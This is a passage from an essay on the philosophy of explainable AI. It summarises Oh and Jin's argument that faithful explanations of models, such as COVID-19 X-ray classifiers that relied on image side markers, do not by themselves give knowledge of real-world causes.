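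The first example is a set of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A faithful explanation showed that the networks relied partly on markers indicating the left or right side of the image. Researchers confirmed this by swapping the markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output much more than swapping random patches did. The markers helped the networks distinguish positive from negative images because the two groups had come from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

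Testing elsewhere exposed that fault, but it cannot expose a misleading feature that accompanies the disease everywhere. Suppose sick patients always lie in a different position from healthy ones. A network that detects the position will make the same predictions in every hospital as one that detects the disease, and collecting more ordinary cases will not distinguish them. Researchers would need an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one. They could get it by editing an image or finding a ward where everyone lies in the same position, but either approach would require them to already know something about the disease and how hospitals take X-rays.

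Oh and Jin then remove misleading features. They imagine two models that match the world on every possible input. One has an internal structure like the world's, while the other's structure is different. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can have a perfectly faithful explanation. A scientist with the first model would draw true conclusions about the world from its explanation, but only by luck, because the evidence would be just as good with the second model.

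Scientists can build their knowledge of causes into a model so that its structure has to match the world's. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation of such a model would describe part of the world's structure. But the scientists put that part into the model themselves, and the model may still carry out each step differently from how nature does.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that post-hoc explanations can give justified scientific understanding even though they only approximate a model. Oh and Jin agree that these explanations can suggest how something might work, provided that scientists connect the suggestion to existing theory or test it against the world. They also accept Durán's reliabilism for predictions, so a hospital can have good grounds for relying on a network's diagnoses while its researchers still need separate experiments to find out whether the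 features the network uses have anything to do with the disease.
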